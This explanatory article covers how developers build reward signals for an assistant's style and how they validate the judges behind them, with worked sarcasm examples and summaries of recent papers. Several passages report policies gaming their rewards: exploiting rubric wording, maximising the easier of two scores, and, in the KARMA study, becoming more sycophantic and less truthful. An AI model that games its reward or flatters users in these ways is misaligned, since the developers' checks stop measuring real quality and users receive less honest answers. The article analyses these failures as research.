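The study used one-word answers about values, which are fairly different from tone of voice, and it did not test whether the bias changes how an assistant writes after RL. But warmth is close to the relationship words in the experiment, and a developer training a single style may have only a few thousand preference pairs. With little effort, the developer could train reward models from two base models on the same pairs and check whether they rank new replies in the same order.

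### Style classifiers

To train a classifier, the developer needs texts labeled by style rather than comparisons. Such datasets exist for many styles. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), de Langis, Koo and Kang trained five classifiers on top of Llama 2 7B and used them as rewards. They measured each classifier by its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The sentiment and formality classifiers both scored 0.90, toxicity 0.80, irony 0.78 and emotion 0.53. The irony classifier learned from tweets, so it may be less reliable on an assistant's answers.

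A classifier's probability estimates whether a style is present, not how well the writer has used it. A reply that scores 0.99 for irony isn't necessarily wittier than one that scores 0.80, but RL rewards it more, so training favors obvious irony. Deadpan remarks would score low because they work by being easy to miss.

The labels also determine what counts as the style. When de Langis and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to be positive and formal, their classifiers found both styles in 94.5% of its completions, compared with 17.8% when they asked for negative and informal. They attribute the poor results for informality partly to a mismatch between what GPT-4 writes when asked to be informal and what the classifier labels informal. A policy trained with that classifier as its reward would learn to write what the classifier labels informal.

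### Similarity to an author's texts

When the target is one writer's style, the writer's own texts can serve as the standard, so nobody has to describe the style. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write stories in the style of Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Thomas Hardy and Charles Dickens.

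Liu and colleagues used an embedding model as the judge. Such a model converts a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Developers normally train these models to match texts by meaning, so at first they measure style poorly. Liu and colleagues tested four of them on passages of 500 to 3,000 words from novels. The model they eventually chose gave an average similarity of 0.720 for pairs of passages by the same author and 0.664 for pairs by different authors. The gap, 0.057 before rounding, was about the size of the ordinary variation between pairs.

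To improve the judge they needed pairs with graded labels. If it had learned only "same author" and "different author", it might have scored nearly all of the policy's early attempts close to zero, leaving GRPO with little to compare. They took 978 books by 489 authors from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and paired passages only within the same subject category, so that the topic would give less away. Then they removed between 10% and 90% of the sentences from copies of the passages and had a language model, GPT-oss-20B, write replacements. The labels worked as follows:

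- 1.0 for two original passages from different books by one author.
- 0.6 to 0.9 for two partly rewritten passages from different books by one author.
- 0.1 to 0.4 for two partly rewritten passages by different authors.
- 0.0 for two original passages by different authors.

If the model rewrote fractions a and b of the two passages in a pair, the pair's label was ((1 − a²)(1 − b²))², rounded to the nearest tenth. Two passages by Austen, each 30% rewritten, would get 0.7. The formula makes less sense for passages by different authors. A passage by Austen and one by Hardy would get 0.3 if the model rewrote half of each and 0.1 if it rewrote 70% of each, although more rewriting by the same model should make them more alike.

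After training on 100,000 such pairs, the judge was tested on authors outside its training set and gave an average score of 0.679 to same-author passages and 0.273 to different-author ones. The gap had grown from 0.057 to 0.406. Liu and colleagues' breakdown by passage length implies smaller gaps, about 0.02 before training and 0.28 after, but the improvement is still large. At 1,500 words, roughly the length of the stories, the two averages are 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a same-author pair would outscore a different-author pair about nine times in ten.

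The story model went through SFT before RL. GPT-oss-120B, a larger model, wrote 80,000 stories from fifty plots, along with versions imitating each of the four target books. The style judge filtered these, and the small model trained on what remained. Liu and colleagues then ran GRPO separately for each author, with sixteen rollouts per prompt and this reward:

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

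The style score was the similarity between the story and a passage from the target book, such as *Pride and Prejudice* for Austen. For content, another language model rated grammar, clarity, coherence and concision on a scale up to nine, which was rescaled to 0 to 0.9. The model halved the rating if the story strayed from the plot, and capped it at two if the story named the author or the book. The completeness score checked the length and whether the story ended with "THE END". The scores were weighted so that a rise of 0.2 in similarity counted as much as four points on the writing rating, so the policy could gain reward from prose that sounded more like Austen but read considerably worse.

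Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty too weak to restrain the model much. They tried five values of β on Twain and chose 0.0005, because with larger values the reward was lower and training often deteriorated midway. The final scores appear below, next to those of GPT-oss-120B, the best of the four larger models they prompted without further training.

| Target author | Trained 8B model | GPT-oss-120B |
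|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

On this scale, a story scores 1 if it matches its reference at least as well as the top quarter of genuine same-author pairs match each other. The Austen model therefore came close to a level that most pairs of passages by one real author don't reach. It may imitate Austen very well, but it may also have learned whatever the judge happens to measure. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the same judge filtered the SFT data, supplied the main reward and produced the final scores, and the study reports no ratings by human readers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores may still depend partly on vocabulary and meaning, and that training on so few plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings. They did keep *Pride and Prejudice*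 and Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the judge's training data, so it had not memorized those two books. They suggest that Dickens and Hardy scored lower because of the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect in *Tess*.

The study also doesn't report a score for the model after SFT alone. The SFT data included imitations of the four target books, and the judge had removed the weakest ones, so SFT could account for much of the lead over GPT-oss-120B. The results show that SFT followed by RL scored highly with this judge, but not how much RL contributed.

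### Rubrics

A language model can judge whether a response fits a style that the developer can describe, even if no dataset or reference texts exist for it. The developer writes a rubric, the model scores how well the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores.

For the sarcastic assistant, the rubric might give a weight of 5 to a correct answer, 5 to not mocking the user, 3 to dry humour and 1 to brevity. A short, correct reply with dry humour that mocks the user scores 9 out of 14, or 0.64. A short, correct reply with no humour and no mockery scores 11 out of 14, or 0.79. If the developer raised the weight on dry humour from 3 to 8, the mocking reply would score 14 out of 19, or 0.74, and the humourless one 11 out of 19, or 0.58. The developer can read and change this trade-off in the rubric, whereas in a reward model it would be hidden in the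 network's parameters.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution of general principles from the rubric for a particular prompt. The constitution might call for deadpan humour while the rubric for a message about a dying grandfather forbids it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a new rubric for each turn of a conversation. One model writes the rubric, and a second, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores the empathetic reply against it during GRPO.

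Existing rubric templates may undervalue style. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. They list facts and safety as essential and style as optional, or "nice-to-have". This is sensible when the developer mainly wants correct answers, but if a developer copied the template to train a persona, the persona would have little effect on the reward.

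Rubrics can also become less useful as the policy finds ways to satisfy their wording. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model revises part of the rubric during training while another part stays fixed. The model's prompt includes the sample lesson "Rubric for 'wit' is prone to sarcasm hacks". This is an illustration, not an experimental finding, but the failure is likely because a cutting remark is an easy way to look witty. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also changes the criteria during training, and its judge compares rollouts in pairs. The trained model's creative writing won 70.5% of comparisons with the base model's. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas the baselines stalled or collapsed within a few hundred.

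### A judge that reasons before it scores

A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict, whereas a standard reward model produces a score in one step. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model for fiction. The model is given the characters, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional effect, then picks the better continuation.

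To train their judge, Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had labelled without giving reasons. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reasoning. It judged each pair twice, with the stories in both orders, because language-model judges can favour a story for its position. Li and colleagues kept the reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 examples for SFT. They used the remaining pairs, plus others on which several strong models agreed, for a round of GRPO in which the judge received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An appendix to the paper describes the preference labels as machine-made, so it is unclear how much of the judge's training reflects the screenwriters' taste.

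On 500 test pairs labeled by screenwriters, the largest version agreed with their labels 63.1% of the time after SFT and 68.3% after GRPO. A Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted as judges, reached 60.0% and 62.0%. The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* reports a wider gap on another set of writing preferences, with 81.8% for reward models that reason and 52.7% for standard ones.

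Verdicts on pairs of stories have to be converted into rewards for individual stories. During RL, Li and colleagues picked one story at random from each group of rollouts as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it lost. A story slightly better than the reference therefore gets the same reward as a much better one. If the reference is the best story in the group, all the others get −1, so the rewards don't distinguish between them.

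Even so, on 300 new prompts, human raters preferred the RL model's stories to those of the same model after SFT alone 72.4% of the time. They preferred the SFT model's stories 17.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Unlike Liu and colleagues' experiment, this comparison separates the effect of RL from that of the earlier SFT stage, although it concerns the general quality of stories and not a particular style. In another comparison, which changed only the judge, training with the reasoning judge beat training with the Bradley–Terry reward model 62.7% of the time. The reasoning judge therefore improved the results noticeably, even though it still disagreed with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs.

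### Combining several rewards

A brief such as "drily sarcastic but never cruel" needs at least two scores, which must be combined into a single reward for RL. Adding them lets the policy do well by maximizing the easier one. De Langis and colleagues compared five ways of combining classifiers, using PPO to train Llama 2 7B to continue tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles from their first four words.

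The first method added the classifiers' probabilities. The second calibrated the probabilities before adding them, so that predictions given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. The third added the raw scores that the classifiers convert into probabilities. These scores have no upper limit. The fourth gave +1 for each style with a probability of at least 0.5 and −1 for each style below that.

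Their own proposal, dynamic weighting, gives more weight to whichever style the text is furthest from achieving. It measures that distance by the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss, which for a two-way classifier is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the wanted style. The weights sum to 1. Each style then adds its weight times 1 − p to the reward if p is above 0.5, and subtracts it otherwise.

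Take three replies from the sarcastic assistant, scored by one classifier for sarcasm and another for kindness.

| Reply (sarcasm, kindness) | Sum of probabilities | +1 or −1 each | Dynamic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel (0.99, 0.30) | 1.29 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Moderate (0.62, 0.62) | 1.24 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Clear on both (0.95, 0.95) | 1.90 | 2 | 0.05 |

Adding the probabilities ranks the cruel reply above the moderate one, while the other two methods rank the moderate one higher. Oddly, though, once a style's probability passes 0.5 under dynamic weighting, its contribution shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain, so the reply that clearly has both styles gets a lower reward than the moderate one. This might discourage exaggeration, but de Langis and colleagues don't present that as a goal. Another version of the formula in their paper multiplies the weights by the classifier outputs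 directly and doesn't have this effect.

In their experiments, the classifiers that supplied the rewards also measured how often a completion had both target styles.

| Reward | Negative and informal | Negative and formal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Sum of probabilities | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| Sum of calibrated probabilities | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Sum of raw scores | 52.7% | 16.4% |
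| +1 or −1 each | 56.8% | 38.9% |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.3% | 37.5% |

The last two methods perform similarly and clearly better than the rest, so the simple +1 or −1 rule looks like a reasonable default. Raw scores also produced less natural text for the negative and informal pair, and in a small check on 100 prompts, human raters preferred completions from dynamic weighting. Rare combinations remained hard to learn. Dynamic weighting raised the share of positive and formal completions from 35% to 70%, but the share of negative and formal ones stayed below 40%. De Langis and colleagues attribute this partly to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a model that seldom writes text that is both negative and formal. The same problem could affect sarcasm that is also kind.

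They then added a reward for irony to the positive and formal model. The classifier labeled 66.6% of its completions as ironic, but it had already labeled 57.1% as ironic when nothing rewarded irony. The model continued one irritated tweet to an airline with "I'd be irate too. Thank you for your assistance!" This could be ironic or simply polite, and a classifier with an F1 of 0.78 will often confuse the two.

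Training for one set of styles also shifted others. The positive and formal model expressed more joy than the positive and informal one, and the negative and formal model expressed more anger than its informal counterpart, although no reward scored joy or anger. Training also changed factual claims. The original Llama 2 described Dwight as a city in Illinois, but three of the four models trained for a pair of styles placed it in Michigan or Iowa. In a sample of 60 Wikipedia prompts, the trained models changed 11.7% of the original model's true claims and 65% of its false ones. Sampling the original model a second time would also have changed some claims, but the study doesn't report how many. Still, the reward did not discourage such changes, because every classifier scored only style.

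More recent work often makes the style reward depend on the content. *MusicTwins* (2026) trains audio-language models to respond to music as particular people would. A prompted model rates from 1 to 5 how well an answer agrees with the person's own, and the rating becomes a reward from 0 to 1. Only answers rated at least 4 can earn bonuses, which are 0.15 for matching the person's writing style and 0.15 for matching their personality. If the rewards for the five ratings are evenly spaced, a 4 earns 0.90 with the style bonus and 1.05 with both, while a 5 with neither earns 1.00. The style bonus can therefore make up for the lower rating only when combined with the personality bonus.

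A stricter version sets the whole reward to zero when the content fails. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) does this for synthetic speech spoken in character. If the error rate in the spoken words passes a threshold, the speech gets no reward for expressive delivery. This is meant to prevent what the paper calls "expressive gibberish". For the sarcastic assistant, the equivalent rule would give zero reward to any reply that gets the capital of Australia wrong or mocks the user, however funny it is.

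The developer must still choose the weights and thresholds for such rules, usually by trial. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), which trains a model to understand the humor in cartoon captions, compared equal weights for accuracy, perception and style with weights that favoured accuracy. Favouring accuracy improved the ranking of captions by 4.7 percentage points but made matching captions to cartoons 1.3 points worse. If a threshold is strict, every rollout for a prompt may fail it early in training, which leaves GRPO with no difference in reward to learn from, so the developer may need to start with a looser one.

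## How do we know the judge of style is right?

A judge of style is right when its scores match the opinions of the people the developer wants to please. To check this, the developer collects human judgements that were not used to build the judge and measures how often its scores match them. Sarcasm is hard to check because people often disagree about what is sarcastic.

### Collecting human judgements

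One method is to show a reader two responses and ask which is better. Most readers find this easy, but their answers don't show whether either response is good. If the sarcasm developer shows readers two cruel replies, one will still be chosen as better. A rating scale avoids this problem, because a reader can give both replies the lowest score. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, used a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" sarcastic. However, readers use scales differently, so two readers who agree about a reply may still give it different scores.

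Researchers can also ask writers whether their own text was meant to have the style. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it without the sarcasm. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

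The easiest labels to collect come from people who weren't trying to annotate anything. Many older datasets count a tweet as sarcastic if it has the hashtag #sarcasm, and some newer ones count a story or comment as good if Reddit users voted for it. Oprea and Magdy looked at 1,832 tweets from an older dataset whose annotators had read the tweets with such hashtags removed. The annotators had labeled 58% of the hashtagged tweets as not sarcastic. Some of these tweets may have been about sarcasm, and others may have needed the hashtag for readers to notice the sarcasm. *Beyond Correctness* criticizes LitBench, a benchmark that takes preferences between stories from Reddit votes, for confusing preference with popularity and timing.

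### Intended and perceived sarcasm

For 459 of the tweets in *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy compared the writer's own label with the majority view of three readers. The readers were all the same gender and from the same country, to reduce cultural differences.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm. Of the tweets they took to be sarcastic, 45% weren't meant that way.

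For an assistant, the readers' labels matter more. A user who takes a sarcastic answer literally gets the wrong information, and a user who takes a sincere one as mockery is hurt, whatever the developer intended. So the labels should come from people who resemble the assistant's users. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate humour and sarcasm, cites evidence that older people have more trouble recognizing intended sarcasm than younger people do. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment in which Indian linguists relabeled tweets that Americans had labeled. The Indian annotators disagreed with the Americans, and with each other, more than the Americans disagreed among themselves.

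Readers can notice the same cues and still reach different verdicts. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, three annotators labeled 41%, 46% and 31% of the same 436 items as sarcastic. Interviews afterwards showed that all three had recognized the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much evidence they needed. This is a problem for a developer who wants dry humour, which gives readers little evidence. In *Sarc7* (2025), trained annotators sorted sarcastic lines from television into seven types, and they found deadpan, polite and brooding sarcasm the hardest to label consistently.

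A judge may also need context to recognize a style. In one example from Jang and Frassinelli's dataset, a friend gives the speaker, who owns no plants, a watering can, and the speaker replies, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Without the context, this sounds like a practical plan, so a judge that reads only the response, as most style classifiers do, would have little chance of recognizing the sarcasm.

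### Raw agreement and kappa

In the table above, readers and writers agreed on 61 + 322 = 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83%. But most of the tweets weren't sarcastic, so even unrelated labels would often agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Writers labeled 87 of the 459 tweets as sarcastic, and readers labeled 111. If these labels were unrelated, both would be "sarcastic" for 87/459 × 111/459 = 4.6% of tweets and "not sarcastic" for 372/459 × 348/459 = 61.4%, so they would agree on 66.0% by chance. They actually agreed on 83.4%. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) = 0.51.

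A judge that labeled every tweet "not sarcastic" would agree with the writers 81% of the time, almost as often as the readers did, but its kappa would be zero. Similarly, if 5% of the assistant's replies are cruel, a judge that never labels a reply cruel is right 95% of the time. The developer should therefore put plenty of cruel replies in the test set and count how many the judge catches.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, compared a language-model judge with a human coder. They agreed 94.7% of the time both on whether a conversation was sycophantic and on whether it used a persuasion technique called validation. Kappa was 0.64 for sycophancy but 0.000 for validation, which appeared in almost every conversation. With only 19 conversations, a single disagreement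 brought kappa to zero. It makes sense to report kappa together with raw agreement and the number of items with each label.

People usually agree only modestly on what is sarcastic. The table below includes two older datasets that Jang and Frassinelli describe, MUStARD (scenes from television comedies) and Sarcasm Corpus V2 (posts from debate sites). It also includes *ProSarc* (2026), in which two people judged 50 clips by sound alone. A sarcasm-detection model's predictions for these clips had low confidence, so the clips were probably harder to judge than average. Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

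| What people judged | Judges per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, *iSarcasm* | 3 | Kappa 0.36 to 0.39 for each pair of readers |
| Television scenes, MUStARD | 2 | Kappa 0.23 for most scenes, 0.59 for the rest |
| Audio clips, *ProSarc* | 2 | Kappa 0.34 |
| Replies in imagined conversations, Jang and Frassinelli | 6, then 4 | Kendall's W 0.46, then 0.56 |
| Debate posts, Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 9 | 80% raw agreement |

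These figures limit what a developer can expect from a judge. If two readers agree at a kappa of 0.4, no judge can agree closely with both. Averaging several readers gives a steadier standard but hides minority reactions. A developer who has promised "never cruel" should care if one reader in five finds a reply cruel. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, keeps every annotator's label for a similar reason. Its data include Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm ratings and yes-or-no irony labels for 18,778 online replies in nine languages.

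### How well models recognize sarcasm

In 2019, the best specialized model that Oprea and Magdy tested had an F1 score of 0.87 on a dataset labeled by hashtag but only 0.36 on *iSarcasm*, where human readers scored 0.62. The models had learned the narrower skill of finding the sort of sarcasm that people mark with hashtags.

Recent language models are more flexible, but their published results are still far from perfect. Studies often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic items. Guessing scores about 50% when the two are equally common. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports 67% for GPT-4o on MUStARD++, an enlarged version of the television dataset. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, tested open models that take in video, sound and text. Without extra training, these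 scored 50% to 63% on MUStARD++ and 52% to 65% on Chinese stand-up comedy. A model with seven billion parameters scored 72% and 77% on the two datasets after SFT and RL on the task. A support vector machine, a much older type of classifier, scored 70% and 74% when trained on the same data. The largest language model tested had 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may well do better.

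Even a good detector may have learned the wrong kind of sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli trained classifiers on each of four sarcasm datasets, and most did poorly when tested on the others. The dataset of debate posts had the most aggressive sarcasm, the tweets had the most self-deprecation, and the television scenes and imagined conversations had more friendly mockery. A classifier trained on the debate posts could easily reward the assistant for the sneering its developer wants to avoid.

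### Testing for bias

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, so the usual test is to show it each pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with the help of human critiques, does this for 2,480 comparisons from LitBench and averages the accuracy over all 4,960 verdicts. A judge that always picks the first response then scores 50%. But the average doesn't show how often position decides the verdict. A judge with 60% accuracy might be right about 60% of pairs in both orders, or right in both orders about only 20% and choose by position for the rest. The developer should therefore also count how often the verdict stays the same after the swap.

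Judges can mistake length for quality. The simplest test uses pairs of responses of roughly equal length. Another is to calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores after removing the effect of length from both.

A language model judge may also favour writing like its own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges score text that is predictable to them higher than human raters do, and that they favour answers from related models. Its own experiment used OLMo-2, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. Post-training made the model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when judging. The post-trained versions had a more basic problem with judging which story was more creative. All of them failed a simple competence check that both base models passed, and some defaulted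 to one answer position when the text was scrambled. The sarcasm developer could run a similar check by shuffling the words of a good dry reply and seeing whether the judge prefers the original.

### Consistency and validity

A judge can give a response the same score every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. The raters may have agreed so closely because the answers came from a small GPT-2 model and many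 had obvious faults. They were also scoring general quality, and would probably agree less about style.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap when a language model marked and categorized passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. The model's categories had an average agreement of 0.875 across repeated runs, well above the agreement between human annotators. But its F1 score against the human annotations in Hausa was 0.08 under the strictest comparison.

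Some studies check only whether the judge is consistent. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge of factual accuracy regraded 200 texts under a reworded prompt, and the new grades agreed with the earlier ones at a kappa of 0.744. No human read the texts, so the judge could be consistently wrong. Consistency still matters, especially with GRPO, which magnifies small random differences in scores.

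### Using a separate judge after training

After RL has trained a model to score well with a judge, that judge's scores are weak evidence that the model's style has improved. This was the problem with the Jane Austen imitations.

In *SarcasmReasoner*, a human check confirmed the largest gain in a reward model's scores but not the smaller ones. Li and colleagues used the reward model to score whether a model's explanations of sarcasm matched what was in the clip. On MUStARD++, adding this reward to RL raised the score for visual evidence from 43 to 88 out of 100, and the scores for text and sound by five to seven points. Three people then compared explanations from the models trained with and without the reward model, using 50 clips from each dataset. For visual evidence on MUStARD++, they preferred the model trained with it 55% of the time and the other model 14% of the time. They had no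 clear preference for text or sound.

A different language model can replace the human raters when money is short. But it may share the first judge's faults, particularly if both models come from the same family, so at least some of the final evidence should come from people.

### WritingPreferenceBench

A judge with no sense of style can still use spelling, factual accuracy or length to pick the better of two texts. WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, tries to remove these clues. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed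 on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres.

The benchmark tested four standard reward models, which output a score directly, and three that reason first. This table shows how often each model picked the response the annotators preferred.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
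|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard models average 52.7%, close to chance, although RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is too high to be luck. The six results for reasoning models average about 65%, and the 81.8% reported in the abstract comes from one model in one language. All three reasoning models come from the same project, RM-R1, so their training data may explain their advantage as much as their reasoning does. Fourteen language models prompted as judges averaged about 54%, and those that reasoned at length were no better overall than those that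 didn't.

AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, though leaving one of them out raises the standard models' average by less than a point. The preferred and rejected responses were only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long responses accounts for much of the gap. A judge that simply favored longer text might therefore score above 50%, which could partly explain some of the better scores.

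Agreement with the annotators varied widely between genres. AceMath agreed with them on 18% of Chinese poetry pairs and 62% of Chinese role-playing pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 72% on English poetry and 22% on English scripts. Some of these differences are probably chance, because some genres had very few pairs (judging from the percentages, about 11 for Chinese poetry and 23 for English scripts). The low scores on scripts are less likely to be chance, because thirteen of the fourteen prompted judges scored below 50% on them. The judges had a common preference on those pairs that differed from the annotators'. The category closest to sarcasm is "funny" writing, which includes absurd and satirical internet humour. The prompted judges scored between 41% and 59% on it in English.

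Those judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a sample from the benchmark, with every pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, or 57% with a rubric. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached 64% when it reasoned first, with or without a rubric. The sample had only 526 comparisons, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

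A judge can be useful without being very accurate, as the reasoning judge in *Rewarding Creativity* was. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of rollouts, but RL reinforces errors that the judge makes consistently.

### KARMA: Reddit votes as a reward

A judge that accurately predicts held-out labels can still train a model badly if the labels measure the wrong thing. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained models to "read the room" by rewarding replies that Reddit users would be likely to vote for. They collected about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. Comments in popular communities get higher scores, so they counted a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered.

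The reward model was a version of Llama with one billion parameters. It took the post, the parent comment and some competing replies as input, and estimated the probability that a new comment was rewarding. It classified 70.8% of held-out comments correctly, and would score a random rewarding comment higher than a random unrewarding one about 75% of the time.

Scott and Roberts then used PPO to train six models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families under two conditions, with the same reward model in both. The prompts came from UltraChat, a curated set of ordinary chat conversations, in the "benign" condition and from Reddit in the "toxic" condition. The table shows scores on a humour benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognize jokes, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it resists common misconceptions. Higher is better for both, so a truthfulness score of −20 is better than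 −30.

| Model | Humour: before / benign / toxic | Truthfulness: before / benign / toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| Llama-8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
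| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

Scott and Roberts report a statistically significant rise in every model's humour score, but the largest gain was 0.029. All the scores stayed near 0.5, about what guessing would achieve on an evenly split yes-or-no test. Recognizing a joke is also a different skill from making one, and the study has no human ratings of the trained models' replies. Other effects depended on the prompts. Benign training made five of the six models less toxic, while toxic training made the two Falcon models and Llama more toxic.

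Truthfulness fell in all six models under benign training. Under toxic training, it fell in three models and rose in the three Pythia models, although the abstract describes the loss as consistent across all conditions. Two Pythia models of very different sizes ended up with almost the same truthfulness score, which suggests the score may reflect something besides truthfulness. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward discourages accuracy, because models in the benign condition never saw Reddit text and their general knowledge scores barely dropped. This is plausible because a confident falsehood can be popular. But they didn't train a model on an unrelated reward for comparison, so PPO itself may have caused some of the loss.

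Both conditions used RL, and the only baseline was each model before training, so the experiment can't show whether SFT on popular comments would have worked better.

Scott and Roberts's most useful result for anyone building a judge came from a second reward model that was also given the community's name and the time of posting. It predicted votes three to four percent more accurately. But when they used it to train Falcon-1B, the humour score fell to 0.491, below its starting value, and the model became more sycophantic. Toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas the original reward model had lowered it to 0.041. Pythia-1B scored slightly worse on humour but became less toxic. Scott and Roberts suggest that the second reward model had learned a shortcut. The community and the hour help predict a comment's votes, but they are little help in judging whether it suits the conversation. An assistant's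 reply has neither, so a judge that relies on them has less information for scoring rollouts. A developer choosing between two judges should therefore try a short training run with each and have people read the results.

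## How far can imitation of examples go?

SFT doesn't need a judge during training, so a developer with good examples avoids most of the difficulties of building one. The best evidence on how far examples can take a model's style comes from fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) report experiments in which trained writers and language models imitated fifty acclaimed authors.

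The two papers almost certainly describe a single experiment, so the 2026 paper is not a replication. Both have 28 expert writers, the same 50 authors, the same three models and 240 pairs of texts, and both print the same comment by a judge on an imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. The 2026 paper uses a majority vote to decide each pair and adds interviews with 21 of the writers. The 2025 paper counts every judgement separately, and its current version has 516 lay readers, up from 131.

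### Imitating fifty authors

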